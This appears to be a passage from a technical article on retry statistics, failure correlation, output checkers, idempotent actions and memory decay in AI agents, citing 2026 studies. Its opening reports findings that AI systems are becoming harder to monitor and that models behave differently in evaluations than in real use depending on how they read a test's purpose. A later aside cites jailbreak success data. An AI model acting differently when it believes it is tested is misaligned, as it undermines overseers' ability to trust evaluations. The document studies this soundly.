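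The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before release. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Models can do worse in testing than in real use, which is the opposite of what people fear. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. The agents worked through long tasks in which they might meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations than in real use.

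When Hsu and Arnesen then told the agents only that the task was an evaluation, it made no significant difference, but telling them the evaluation's correct objective and telling them a wrong one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. How a model interprets the purpose of a test can therefore matter more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested.

Repeating a test many times gives a more precise estimate of θ(x) under test conditions, but θ(x) may still be higher or lower in real use. OpenAI has started to track this difference directly by comparing its test results with decisions that agents make in production.

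## How much a retry helps when failures cluster on hard inputs

For a single input, a retry with new random numbers multiplies the failure rate by θ(x). Engineers can rarely use this result directly, because a system receives many different inputs and nobody knows θ(x) for the one that just failed. But hard inputs fail more often, so an input that just failed is probably harder than average, and a retry is less likely to succeed than a first attempt was.

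### The formula for many inputs

Let μ be the average of θ(x) over all the inputs a system receives, with common inputs counting more than rare ones. On any one input, k attempts with new random numbers all fail with probability θ(x)^k. Averaging over the inputs gives

P(all k attempts fail) = E[θ^k]

where E stands for the average. If θ were the same for every input, this would equal μ^k, the figure for independent failures. If θ varies, the probability is higher. For two attempts, this follows from the definition of variance:

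E[θ²] = μ² + Var(θ)

For more attempts, the result follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of an upward-curving function, such as θ^k, is at least as large as the function of the average. Bay and Yearick (2026) use the same argument in *When More Sampling Hurts* to prove that, unless all tasks are equally hard, several attempts are less likely to include a success than independence would imply.

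Both attempts fail with probability μ × r, so the repeat-failure probability is

r = E[θ²] / E[θ] = μ + Var(θ) / μ

This makes r the average of θ over failures, whereas μ is the average over inputs. An input with a θ of 0.8 causes 80 times as many failures as an equally common input with a θ of 0.01, so its θ gets 80 times the weight in r.

The failure correlation ρ puts the variance on a scale from 0 to 1:

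ρ = Var(θ) / (μ(1 − μ))

The denominator is the largest variance θ can have for a given μ. The variance is that large only when every input either always fails or never fails, and ρ is then 1. If all inputs are equally hard, ρ is 0. Combining the formulas for r and ρ gives

r = μ + ρ(1 − μ)

1 − ρ = (1 − r) / (1 − μ)

In the last line, 1 − r is the success rate of retries and 1 − μ is the success rate of first attempts, so an engineer can calculate ρ from a log of retries. If retries succeed 30% as often as first attempts, ρ is 0.7.

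These formulas require attempts on the same input to be independent. Bay and Yearick tested this with public data in which a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. The success rate on a given problem barely changed between sessions, and the correlation that remained after allowing for chance was 0.0007. A serving bug that lasted through both an attempt and its retry would break the assumption.

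### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 tasks are easy, with a θ of 0.02, and 100 are hard, with a θ of 0.82. The component then fails on 10% of tasks overall. The table shows how many of the 1,000 tasks are still unsolved after each number of attempts:

| Attempts | Easy tasks unsolved | Hard tasks unsolved | Total | Total if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
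| 1 | 18 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 0.00001 |

The first attempt solves nearly all the easy tasks, so 82% of the tasks that need a retry are hard. This gives r = 0.676, ρ = 0.64 and a retry factor of about 1.5, compared with 10 if failures were independent. After two failures, almost every remaining task is hard, and a third attempt fails 82% of the time.

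The value of r depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model. If only 50 of the 1,000 tasks were hard, r would fall to 0.57, even though the model would be no better at either kind of task. A value of r measured on a benchmark therefore applies to a real system only if the system receives a similar mix.

### A beta distribution of difficulty

Real tasks usually have many levels of difficulty. A common way to describe them is the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, a and b. The density at θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). The formulas become

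μ = a / (a + b)

ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1)

r = (a + 1) / (a + b + 1)

More generally, after j failures in a row on the same input, the next attempt fails with probability (a + j) / (a + b + j), which rises toward 1 as j grows.

Three components that all fail half the time show how much the shape of the distribution matters:

| a and b | Typical inputs | ρ | r | Retry factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 9 | θ close to 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
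| both 1 | every θ equally common | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| both 0.1 | θ close to 0 or 1 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

### Sticky failures in image editing

*RetryRoute* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured repeat failures in agents that edit images. The agent sends an editing model an image and an instruction, such as to replace a printed word. A second model, the judge, checks whether the result follows the instruction. If the judge rejects the result, the agent retries with a new seed.

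Cui and colleagues tested six open models on three benchmarks, one with instructions in both Chinese and English. They ran the cheapest models with eight seeds and the others with two, and two independent judges scored every image. In all 50 combinations of model, test group and judge, a retry after a failure succeeded only 17% to 53% as often as a first try. By the formula above, ρ was between 0.47 and 0.83.

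FLUX.2 klein, a fast and cheap model, succeeded on 67% of first tries but only 15% of retries, so r is 0.85 and the retry factor is 1.18. If the attempts had been independent, the factor would have been 3. Cui and colleagues call the model's failures "sticky".

The success rate fell because the edits that needed a retry were harder on average. The first failure cannot have caused the second, because each attempt started from the original image and instruction and had no access to earlier results.

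Cui and colleagues prove that differences in difficulty produce this pattern. Their lemma assumes that each request has a hidden difficulty and that a model's attempts are independent once that difficulty is fixed. Under these assumptions, the effect of past failures on the next attempt depends only on how many times each model has failed. Each further failure by a model lowers its chance of success on the next attempt by the variance of its success rate divided by its average failure rate, both taken over the requests that remain. A retry is therefore never more likely to succeed than the attempt before it, and it is less likely whenever the remaining requests differ in difficulty for that model.

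On the English version of one benchmark, FLUX.2 klein succeeded on 14.3% of retries after one failure. It solved 80.4% of the edits within eight attempts, whereas independent attempts would have solved practically all of them. Cui and colleagues did not fit the beta distribution, but their figures allow a rough check of it. Models in this group passed 70% to 75% of first tries under one of the judges. With a first-try rate in that range and a retry rate of 14.3%, a beta distribution predicts that 80% to 84% of the edits are solved within eight attempts, close to the measured 80.4%.

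Repeat failures also increase the time needed for each success. Generating an image takes 5.7 seconds and judging it takes 10. At a 67% success rate, a first attempt takes about 23 seconds per successful edit. Second attempts succeed less often, so they take 110 seconds per successful edit, almost the same as switching to a much slower model that succeeds more often.

The true value of r may be even higher than these figures suggest, because the checks were less reliable on retries. One of the judges confirmed 84% to 93% of the first-try successes that the two judges had approved together, but only 51% to 75% of the successes on retries that they had approved together.

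### Eight attempts at 280 coding projects

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested coding agents on much longer tasks. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is for a change that the project's developers made. The agent starts a new conversation for every request but works on the code it left after the previous one. Nobody tells it whether its earlier work was correct.

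Hidden tests, originally written by the developers, check the code after each request. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the tests that apply at the end. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models eight independent attempts each at every chain, starting each attempt from the project's original code.

Claude Opus 5.5 completed a chain on 66.7% of attempts. At least one of its eight attempts succeeded on 235 of the 280 chains (83.9%), and all eight failed on the other 45. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded on 99.98% of chains, and the model would probably have completed all 280.

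The estimates of r and ρ in the next table come from fitting a beta distribution to the two success rates that Cuadron and Gupta report for each model. Cuadron and Gupta do not estimate either value themselves. For Opus 5.5, a is about 1/6 and b is about 1/3, so r is about 0.78 and ρ is about 0.67.

| Model | One attempt succeeds | At least one of eight succeeds | Same, if independent | Fitted ρ | Fitted r |
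|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 83.9% | 99.98% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 63.9% | 99.8% | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 77.5% | 99.7% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 60.0% | 98.1% | 0.67 | 0.87 |

GPT-6 Astra is 2 points ahead of GLM-5.3-Flash with one attempt but almost 14 points behind with eight, because its failures are more concentrated on the same chains.

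In the fit for Opus 5.5, further attempts quickly lose value. The first attempt fails with probability 0.33, but the next attempt fails with probability 0.78 after one failure, 0.87 after two, and 0.96 after seven. A single retry therefore reduces the failure rate by a factor of only 1.29. Gray's spooler log is at the opposite extreme, with one repeat failure in 132.

These values of r are less certain than the two decimal places suggest. A beta distribution has two parameters, so it can match two success rates exactly even if it is the wrong shape. Other distributions match the Opus 5.5 results too:

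- If the model always failed 16% of chains and failed about 20% of the time on each of the others, r would be 0.59.
- If it never failed 63% of chains and failed 90% of the time on the rest, r would be 0.90.

These are the two extremes, so the published success rates alone put the retry factor between 1.1 and 1.7. The number of successes on each chain would narrow the range. Even the upper limit is far below the factor of 3 that independence implies.

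Some repeated failures may also come from flaws in the benchmark. If a hidden test requires something the request never mentions, an agent can do what the request asks and still fail every time. Cuadron and Gupta had language models examine 4,787 failed requests, and the models attributed 795 of the failures to such tests. However, few of these requests were impossible. Other attempts or other models had passed 1,679 of the 1,733 requests that a model examined a second time, which included all 795.

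Repeated attempts at the same task also provide less information than the same number of independent attempts. Bay and Yearick give a formula from survey research, in which n attempts at each task are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones for estimating the average success rate. With a ρ of 0.67, eight attempts are equivalent to about 1.4. The 2,240 attempts by Opus 5.5 therefore measure its average about as precisely as one attempt at each of 390 different chains would. An engineer who wants a better estimate of μ should add tasks before adding attempts to each task.

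Successes cluster too. *Bank-World* (2026) tested agents on 25 banking tasks with eight attempts each. In one setting, its Opus agent passed 6 tasks on all eight attempts, failed 8 on every attempt and had mixed results on the other 11. Two attempts at the same task both succeeded 32.7% of the time. At that rate, if every task had been equally hard, the agent would have passed about 1% of tasks on all eight attempts, but it passed 24%.

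### Repeated sampling before 2026

Earlier research on the same problem examined how many tasks a model can solve given many attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models attempt mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, one model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. If the attempts had been independent, five would have been enough to pass 56%. The coverage of Gemma-2B, a small model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on a set of competitive programming problems after 10,000 attempts, whereas independent attempts would have reached 86%.

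Bay and Yearick later used the data from this study to estimate ρ for two Llama 3 models. Applying r = μ + ρ(1 − μ) to their estimates gives the last two columns:

| Benchmark and model | One attempt succeeds | ρ | r | Retry factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 77% | 0.47 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| School mathematics, Llama 3 70B | 93% | 0.41 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 27% | 0.48 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
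| Competition mathematics, Llama 3 70B | 48% | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.2 |

The 8B model has almost the same ρ on both benchmarks, but a retry helps it much more on school mathematics because its first attempts succeed more often there. The value of ρ determines only how much lower the success rate of retries is than that of first attempts.

Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of coverage often followed a power law, meaning that it was roughly proportional to the number of attempts raised to a fixed power. This was puzzling because the probability that all k attempts fail on any one problem is θ^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual problems follow the exponential. The average across problems falls more slowly because a few problems have an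 extremely low chance of success, and after many attempts they account for nearly all the remaining failures.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law appears only if enough problems have success rates close to zero. It should therefore disappear when no such problems exist, and they found a case where it did in data on attempts to jailbreak models (get them to ignore their safeguards). Every harmful prompt eventually worked on one Llama model, and the number that had not yet worked fell faster than any power law. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) similarly derives the power law from the number of problems with very low success rates.

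If failure rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is roughly proportional to k^(−b) when k is large. For Opus 5.5 on BOBA-Bench, b is about 1/3, so halving the unsolved share takes eight times as many attempts. Eight attempts left 16% of chains unsolved, and the fit predicts that 64 would leave 8%.

That prediction could easily be too optimistic. If some tasks have a θ of exactly 1, retries never solve them, and the unsolved share levels off above zero. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) allows for this by combining a beta distribution with a separate group of tasks that the model cannot solve. There is some evidence that such a group exists. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on competitive programming problems, and none solved any problem in 10,000 attempts at each. On BOBA-Bench, all ten models failed the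 same 19 chains on all eight attempts. If Opus 5.5 can never complete those 19, its unsolved share will not fall below 7%.

Predicting the result of many attempts from a few is also statistically difficult. A common method plots success against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that the points on such a plot are not independent, because they come from the same attempts, and that the line may not be straight at small numbers of attempts. They fit a beta distribution to the number of successes on each problem and use more of the available attempts on the hardest problems. Their predictions were closer than the straight-line method's to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. Their method assumes that every attempt on a problem has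 the same chance of success, so it doesn't cover agents that learn from earlier failures.

### Rewording the request

If the second attempt uses a reworded prompt with failure probability θ′, and μ′ is the average of θ′, the repeat-failure probability becomes

r = E[θθ′] / E[θ] = μ′ + Cov(θ, θ′) / μ

The covariance, Cov(θ, θ′), is high when both wordings fail on the same tasks. A new wording therefore helps if it fails less often overall or fails on different tasks. If tasks are hard because the model lacks some ability, a new wording may not change how often the model fails or on which tasks.

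Cui and colleagues tested two ways of having a language model that can read images rewrite the instruction before each retry. In the blind version, the model received only the original image and instruction. In the critique version, it also received the failed edit and its score. The judge still checked the result against the original instruction.

With the same average computing time per request, plain retries solved an average of 79.5% of requests across eight test groups, blind rewriting solved 79.8%, and critique rewriting solved 78.9%. Compared with plain retries, blind rewriting ranged from 1.7 points worse to 2.8 points better across the groups, and critique rewriting ranged from 3.4 points worse to 1.1 points better.

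This comparison doesn't isolate r, because plain retries could use whichever model performed best within the budget, while rewriting applied only to the cheap model and each rewrite took two seconds. Cui and colleagues also tested blind rewriting as an added option in their own system, which also switches between models. It raised success by at most 2.2 points and never lowered it significantly. Rewriting seems to help a little in image editing, but it doesn't fix most of the repeated failures.

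### Telling the agent what failed

Specific feedback made a larger difference in BOBA-Bench. After an agent failed a request, Cuadron and Gupta gave it one chance to repair its work. One version of the message told the agent only that verification had failed, and the other also named the failing tests. They tried both versions in the original conversation and in a new one.

| Model and conversation | Repaired, failure message only | Repaired, failing tests named | Retry factor, message only | Retry factor, tests named |
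|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, same conversation | 30.0% | 46.4% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Kimi K3, same conversation | 29.5% | 46.8% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, new conversation | 16.8% | 44.5% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, new conversation | 12.6% | 37.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The retry factors here treat a repair as a second attempt, although the agent edits its faulty code instead of starting again. Naming the failing tests in the message lowered r for all four models, but more than half of the failures remained after the repair. In new conversations, naming them also made Opus 5.5 more likely to break a test that had passed, which happened in 12.0% of repairs, compared with 7.2% when the message did not name the failing tests.

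Repeating the uninformative message was much less effective. GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its failures in the first round, 12% of the remaining ones in the second, and about 2% of those still left by the eighth. After eight rounds it had repaired 54% of the original failures, not much more than it repaired in one round when it knew which tests had failed.

This decline has two possible explanations. The remaining failures may simply be harder, as in image editing, or the agent's earlier attempts may make the next one worse because they are still in the conversation. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models the second effect. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and every later attempt with probability p₁, then

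P(success within K attempts) = p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1))

If the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ = 0.6 and each retry with probability p₁ = 0.3 (both values are made up), at least one of three attempts succeeds 80% of the time. If failed attempts did not affect later ones and p₁ were also 0.6, at least one would succeed 94% of the time.

Retries may succeed less often than first attempts because the retried inputs are harder, or because the failed attempts left in the conversation do harm. An engineer can't tell which from a log of successes and failures, but can find out by retrying the same tasks both from the original input and with the failed attempts still in the conversation. If the retries from the original input succeed more often, the earlier attempts are doing harm. If both kinds fail equally often, difficulty is the likelier explanation.

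*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents based on small language models often repeated a tool call that had just failed, and that telling them not to repeat it did not make repetition less common. Deleting the record of the failed call restored exactly the input that had produced it. The paper concludes that the input for a retry must differ from the original input in some way other than the record of the failed call.

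## Detecting a failure and restoring a clean state before a retry

Every retry factor so far depends on the system detecting the first failure and starting the second attempt from a clean state. Tandem's programmers had to build both capabilities into their machines, using fail-fast processes, transactions and backup processes that started afresh.

By default, a language model's failures are hard to detect because its wrong answers look much like its right ones. Its retries also don't start from a clean state by default. Tool calls from the failed attempt may already have changed a database or sent a message, and the failed attempt often remains in the conversation when the next one begins.

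### Checks that miss wrong answers

Coding agents check their work mostly with tests they write themselves. In the chains of 20 requests that Cuadron and Gupta studied, agents ran tests on 97% of requests. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed the hidden tests for their request, compared with 8.3% of those where the agent's own tests had passed before it submitted. A passing result was therefore almost no evidence that the code was correct. The agents had tested what they built, which was not always what the request asked for.

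Having a model review the finished code was not much better. Each of ten models reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. On average they were right 53% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Seven of the reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all GPT models, were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct implementations.

The strict reviewers were also much more lenient with their own code. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those by other models. These averages therefore understate how often an agent that reviews its own work is likely to miss a failure.

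### Retrying until a checker accepts

Suppose that a system retries until a checker accepts a result. On each attempt, let w be the probability that the result is wrong and the checker accepts it, and let ρ_rej be the probability that the checker rejects the result, whether it is right or wrong. (ρ_rej is unrelated to the failure correlation ρ.) A wrong result can get through on the first attempt, on the second after one rejection, and so on:

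P(accepted result is wrong) = w + ρ_rej × w + ρ_rej² × w + … = w / (1 − ρ_rej)

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that limiting the number of attempts does not change the probability that an accepted result is wrong. Let ρ_rej be the probability that an attempt is rejected, and w the probability that it is wrong but accepted. With at most R attempts, the system accepts a result with probability 1 − ρ_rej^R, and accepts a wrong one with probability w × (1 − ρ_rej^R) / (1 − ρ_rej). The second divided by the first is w / (1 − ρ_rej), which does not depend on R. This assumes that attempts on the same input are independent and that rejected attempts leave no state behind.

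Take a made-up component that gives the right result 60% of the time on some input, and a checker that accepts 90% of right results and 20% of wrong ones. Then w is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, and ρ_rej is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.38. About 13% of accepted results are wrong, however many attempts the system allows:

| Attempts allowed | Right result accepted | Wrong result accepted | Nothing accepted |
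|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% | 38% |
| 2 | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| 3 | 82% | 12% | 5% |
| 10 | 87% | 13% | 0% |

More attempts leave fewer tasks unanswered but increase the share of tasks answered wrongly from 8% to 13%. If a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer, retries may make the system worse.

The checker helps to the extent that it accepts right results more often than wrong ones. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a result is right by the ratio of those two acceptance rates, which is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, in this example. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten code reviewers, the ratio was only 1.2. If an agent gets 16% of requests wrong and retries each one until Opus 5.5 accepts the code, 13.7% of the accepted code will still be wrong. With GPT-6 Astra as the reviewer, the ratio is 1.03 and 15.6% of the accepted code will be wrong, even though Astra rejected more than half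 of the code it reviewed.

In a long task, each accepted step becomes the input for the next, so the checker has to be much more accurate. Liu and colleagues derive that if later steps cannot repair earlier mistakes, fewer than about one in 390 accepted steps can be wrong to guarantee that a 20-step task succeeds 95% of the time. Allowing more attempts at each step does not relax this requirement.

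Rejecting good work by mistake usually does less harm than accepting bad work. Cuadron and Gupta tested this on 100 chains, with a supervisor telling the agent whenever a request had failed and allowing one repair. GPT-5.6 completed 44 chains without the supervisor and 60 with it. It completed 58 when the supervisor also rejected one in ten correct submissions, and 47 when the supervisor rejected half of them. Nearly all the unnecessary repairs left the code working.

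### Later acceptances are less reliable

The formula applies to one input at a time. Across many inputs, the share of accepted results that are wrong rises with each attempt, because the inputs still being retried are harder.

The earlier mixture of 900 easy tasks, with a θ of 0.02, and 100 hard ones, with a θ of 0.82, shows the effect. With the same checker, which accepts 90% of right results and 20% of wrong ones, the outcome is:

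| Attempt | Results accepted | Share of them that are right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 830 | 98% |
| Second | 113 | 90% |
| Third | 25 | 70% |
| Fourth | 11 | 55% |

The checker is equally good at judging every attempt, so the whole decline comes from the change in difficulty. If the checker is also worse at judging hard tasks, the share falls faster.

The image edits that Cui and colleagues studied fit this pattern. Two judges jointly accepted edits, and in all eight test groups, one of those judges confirmed a smaller share of the accepted edits on retries than on first tries. A disagreement between the judges doesn't prove that an edit was wrong. But the confirming judge had contributed to the original decision, so a fully independent judge might have confirmed fewer.

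A checker's average accuracy can hide this decline. Two human annotators agreed with the judges' combined verdict on 83.7% of a sample of edits, but that figure covers first tries and retries together. Cui and colleagues recommend stricter standards for results accepted after a failure. To set such a standard, an engineer needs to measure the checker's accuracy separately for each attempt.

### Repeating and reversing actions

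Retrying a calculation only takes more time, but retrying a payment may charge the customer twice. Gray's transactions prevented this within a database, but an agent often acts on systems that its own software cannot roll back, such as a mail server or another company's website.

An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but adding a comment to the ticket is not. Engineers can make a non-idempotent action safe to repeat by attaching a unique key to the request. The receiving system records each key and ignores later requests with the same key.

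Compensation is a later action that reverses an earlier one, such as a refund after a charge. A saga applies this to long tasks by giving each step its own compensating action. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a rental car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. Compensation is weaker than a transaction because other people can see and respond to the first action before anyone reverses it. It can also leave some effects in place, such as a cancellation fee or an email that was already sent.

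*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) measured what happens when a fault interrupts an agent's action. Xu collected 96 responses in which two language models proposed adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, or changing a case's state. Xu then replayed these proposals through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions, and injected ten kinds of fault. In one, the software crashed after the action had taken effect but before recording that it had. A separate log at the target showed what had happened. The experiment ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, and the main comparisons came out the same on both.

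Three simpler versions of the software had no protection against repeated actions. Each carried out the action more than once in 117 of 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request. The full version, which gave each action a key and kept a durable record of it, never repeated an action in these trials. In a later experiment where the target's reply was late or lost, the simpler versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials and the full version in none.

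All 66 repeats involved alerts or tickets. The simpler versions never moved a case twice, because the target first checked that the case was in the expected state. After the first move it no longer was, so the target rejected the second. Such a check is an easy way to make some actions safe to retry.

Preventing duplicates does not reveal whether the action happened. Xu tested a version that kept the keys and the durable record but did not query the target after a crash. It caused no duplicates, but in all 100 trials in which the crash came after the action took effect, it could not determine whether the action had succeeded. Another version omitted the durable record. In all 170 relevant trials, it left an action that had taken effect with no record of its completion. That version recovered in 200 of 300 trials, while the full version recovered in all 300.

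Because of this protection, the full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also marked an action as complete only if evidence had been saved, so when a fault interrupted the saving, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

The result of 0 repeats in 200 trials is weaker evidence than it looks, because Xu built all the trials from only 24 cases and designed the target to respect the keys. The replays also repeated each recorded action exactly, whereas a model that retries with new random numbers may word a ticket differently. Xu calculated each key partly from the content, so new wording would change the key, and the target might treat the retry as a new action. The software can avoid this by assigning a key to the task before the model writes anything and reusing it on every attempt.

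The faults Xu studied interrupted actions the model had already chosen. If the model chooses to close the wrong ticket, idempotency only guarantees that a retry does no further damage, and someone still has to notice the mistake and reopen the ticket.

### Aging in memory and in code

A model's weights don't change while it runs, but the system around it accumulates conversation history, notes from earlier sessions and files the agent has edited. Errors can build up in all three, and such a buildup is one of Grottke and Trivedi's two explanations for software aging.

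Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, ran agents through 50 simulated sessions and tested them on facts from earlier ones. When GPT-4o-mini repeatedly summarized its history, its memory had lost 88% of the test facts by the end. A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, had lost 56%.

A memory that stored every passage and searched for relevant ones lost nothing, but as similar entries accumulated, the agent's accuracy on unchanged facts fell by 37 percentage points with either model. The agent gave outdated values for more than half of the facts that had changed. With GPT-4o-mini, it rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave someone else's value, so its replies didn't reveal the decline. The design of the memory made a large difference, as Claude Haiku 5.5 lost only 1% of the facts when it managed its own notes.

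Unverified code has a similar effect. Cuadron and Gupta found that a request built on broken code failed about twice as often as one built on clean code. Part of the difference arose because the requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. To allow for this, they also gave three models the same requests on the developers' own correct code:

| Model | Failed on the developers' code | Failed on code with an unnoticed mistake |
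|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference is statistically clear for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 but not for Fable 5. Whether a human or an agent had written the code mattered little. On code that had passed all its tests, agents did only about one percentage point worse when they had written it themselves.

Age alone had a smaller effect than mistakes did. Among chains still free of mistakes, Kimi K3 made its first mistake on 5.1% of requests in the first quarter of a chain and 5.4% in the last. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 1.9% and 3.5%. The chains that go longest without a mistake are probably the easier ones, which may hide some aging. Even so, restarting an agent at regular intervals, the standard remedy for aging, would probably help less than returning to the last verified version after a mistake.

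### Wrong turns in a conversation

Mistakes can also persist within a single conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. One task asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. A model that learns about the melting last may already have answered three hours, when the correct answer is five.

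"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports tests of 15 models on six kinds of task, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average performance was 90% when the models received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 39%, which is more than these figures imply. The models tended to guess missing details, propose a complete solution too early, and keep relying on it after new information had made it wrong.

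The drop already appeared in two-turn conversations, so it is not aging in the strict sense. It is closer to the delayed failures in Grottke and Trivedi's scheme, where an early error causes a visible failure much later.

The models' best runs got only slightly worse. Most of the drop came from a wider gap between the best and worst runs of the same task, so many tasks that failed in one conversation could have succeeded on a retry in another.

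The models in that experiment are now old, but later work found the same problem. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that even frontier models do worse when instructions arrive over several turns. It also reports that training smaller models to respond to the pieces as they would to the complete instruction brought their performance to between 92% and 100% of the single-turn level. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a mismatch between what users intend and what models infer, rather than a lack of ability. Both results suggest that a model can often solve the task if it starts again with everything the user has said in a single message.

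### What a restart recovers and what it loses

A new conversation removes earlier guesses and failed attempts, but it leaves files, stored memories and outside systems unchanged. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by moving three models to a new conversation on the same broken code, without mentioning the mistake. Fable 5 failed the next request 4.1 percentage points more often than when it continued the old conversation, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 showed no clear change. Starting a new conversation on broken code is like starting a Tandem backup without first reversing the half-finished transfer.

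The five models that received only a failure message failed the next request 3% to 12% of the time after a successful code repair and 23% to 31% of the time after an unsuccessful one. Some of this difference may arise because easier mistakes are more likely to be repaired and less likely to be followed by hard requests.

Restarting also discards information that the agent needs. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had added two decorators, which are Python markers that change how a function behaves. The next request, made in a new conversation, was for decorators that could be combined. The agent saw that the previous commit had just added the decorators and concluded that there was no earlier behavior to preserve. Its new design broke two tests from the previous request, and they stayed broken for the rest of the chain.

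A full restart also repeats work that was already correct. Suppose a task has two independent parts and a model solves each half the time. One complete run succeeds 25% of the time, and at least one of four complete runs succeeds 68% of the time. If the system can keep a correct answer to one part while retrying the other, it solves both parts within four attempts each 88% of the time. But this requires a checker that always identifies which answers are correct.

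An agent may not need to keep everything from its earlier work. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* gave four DeepSeek models pairs of mathematics problems. The models solved the second problem 57.2% of the time when the prompt included an answer to the first, 58.3% when it also included the reasoning, and 36.2% when it included neither. The two problems were unrelated and the prompts also gave different instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much reasoning an agent needs when later steps depend on earlier ones.

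Condensing the conversation is a compromise between keeping and discarding it. *MT-OSC*, by Singh, Tu and colleagues, condenses it automatically in the background, which keeps prompts short. Zhu and colleagues point out the risk of having to choose what to keep before knowing what later questions will require.

Another option is to return to the point where the conversation went wrong and keep everything before it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) studies how to find that point. It cites earlier research showing that models can often correct an error once they know where it is, but struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback.

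## Majority votes and different models as redundancy

Unlike a retry, a majority vote over several runs of one model doesn't depend on detecting the first failure. But voting takes more compute, because a vote of five uses five runs on every task, while a retry uses an extra run only after a failure. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as sums, because two correct pieces of code or two good image edits usually differ.

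### Votes on a single input

Take an input with a per-input failure probability θ, and suppose for now that only one wrong answer is possible. With an odd number of votes n, the vote fails when more than half of the runs are wrong:

P(vote fails) = Σ C(n, j) × θ^j × (1 − θ)^(n−j), for j from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n runs are wrong. With five votes and θ = 0.3, exactly three runs are wrong with probability 0.132, four with probability 0.028 and all five with probability 0.002. The vote therefore fails with probability 0.16.

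| θ for one run | 3 votes | 5 votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

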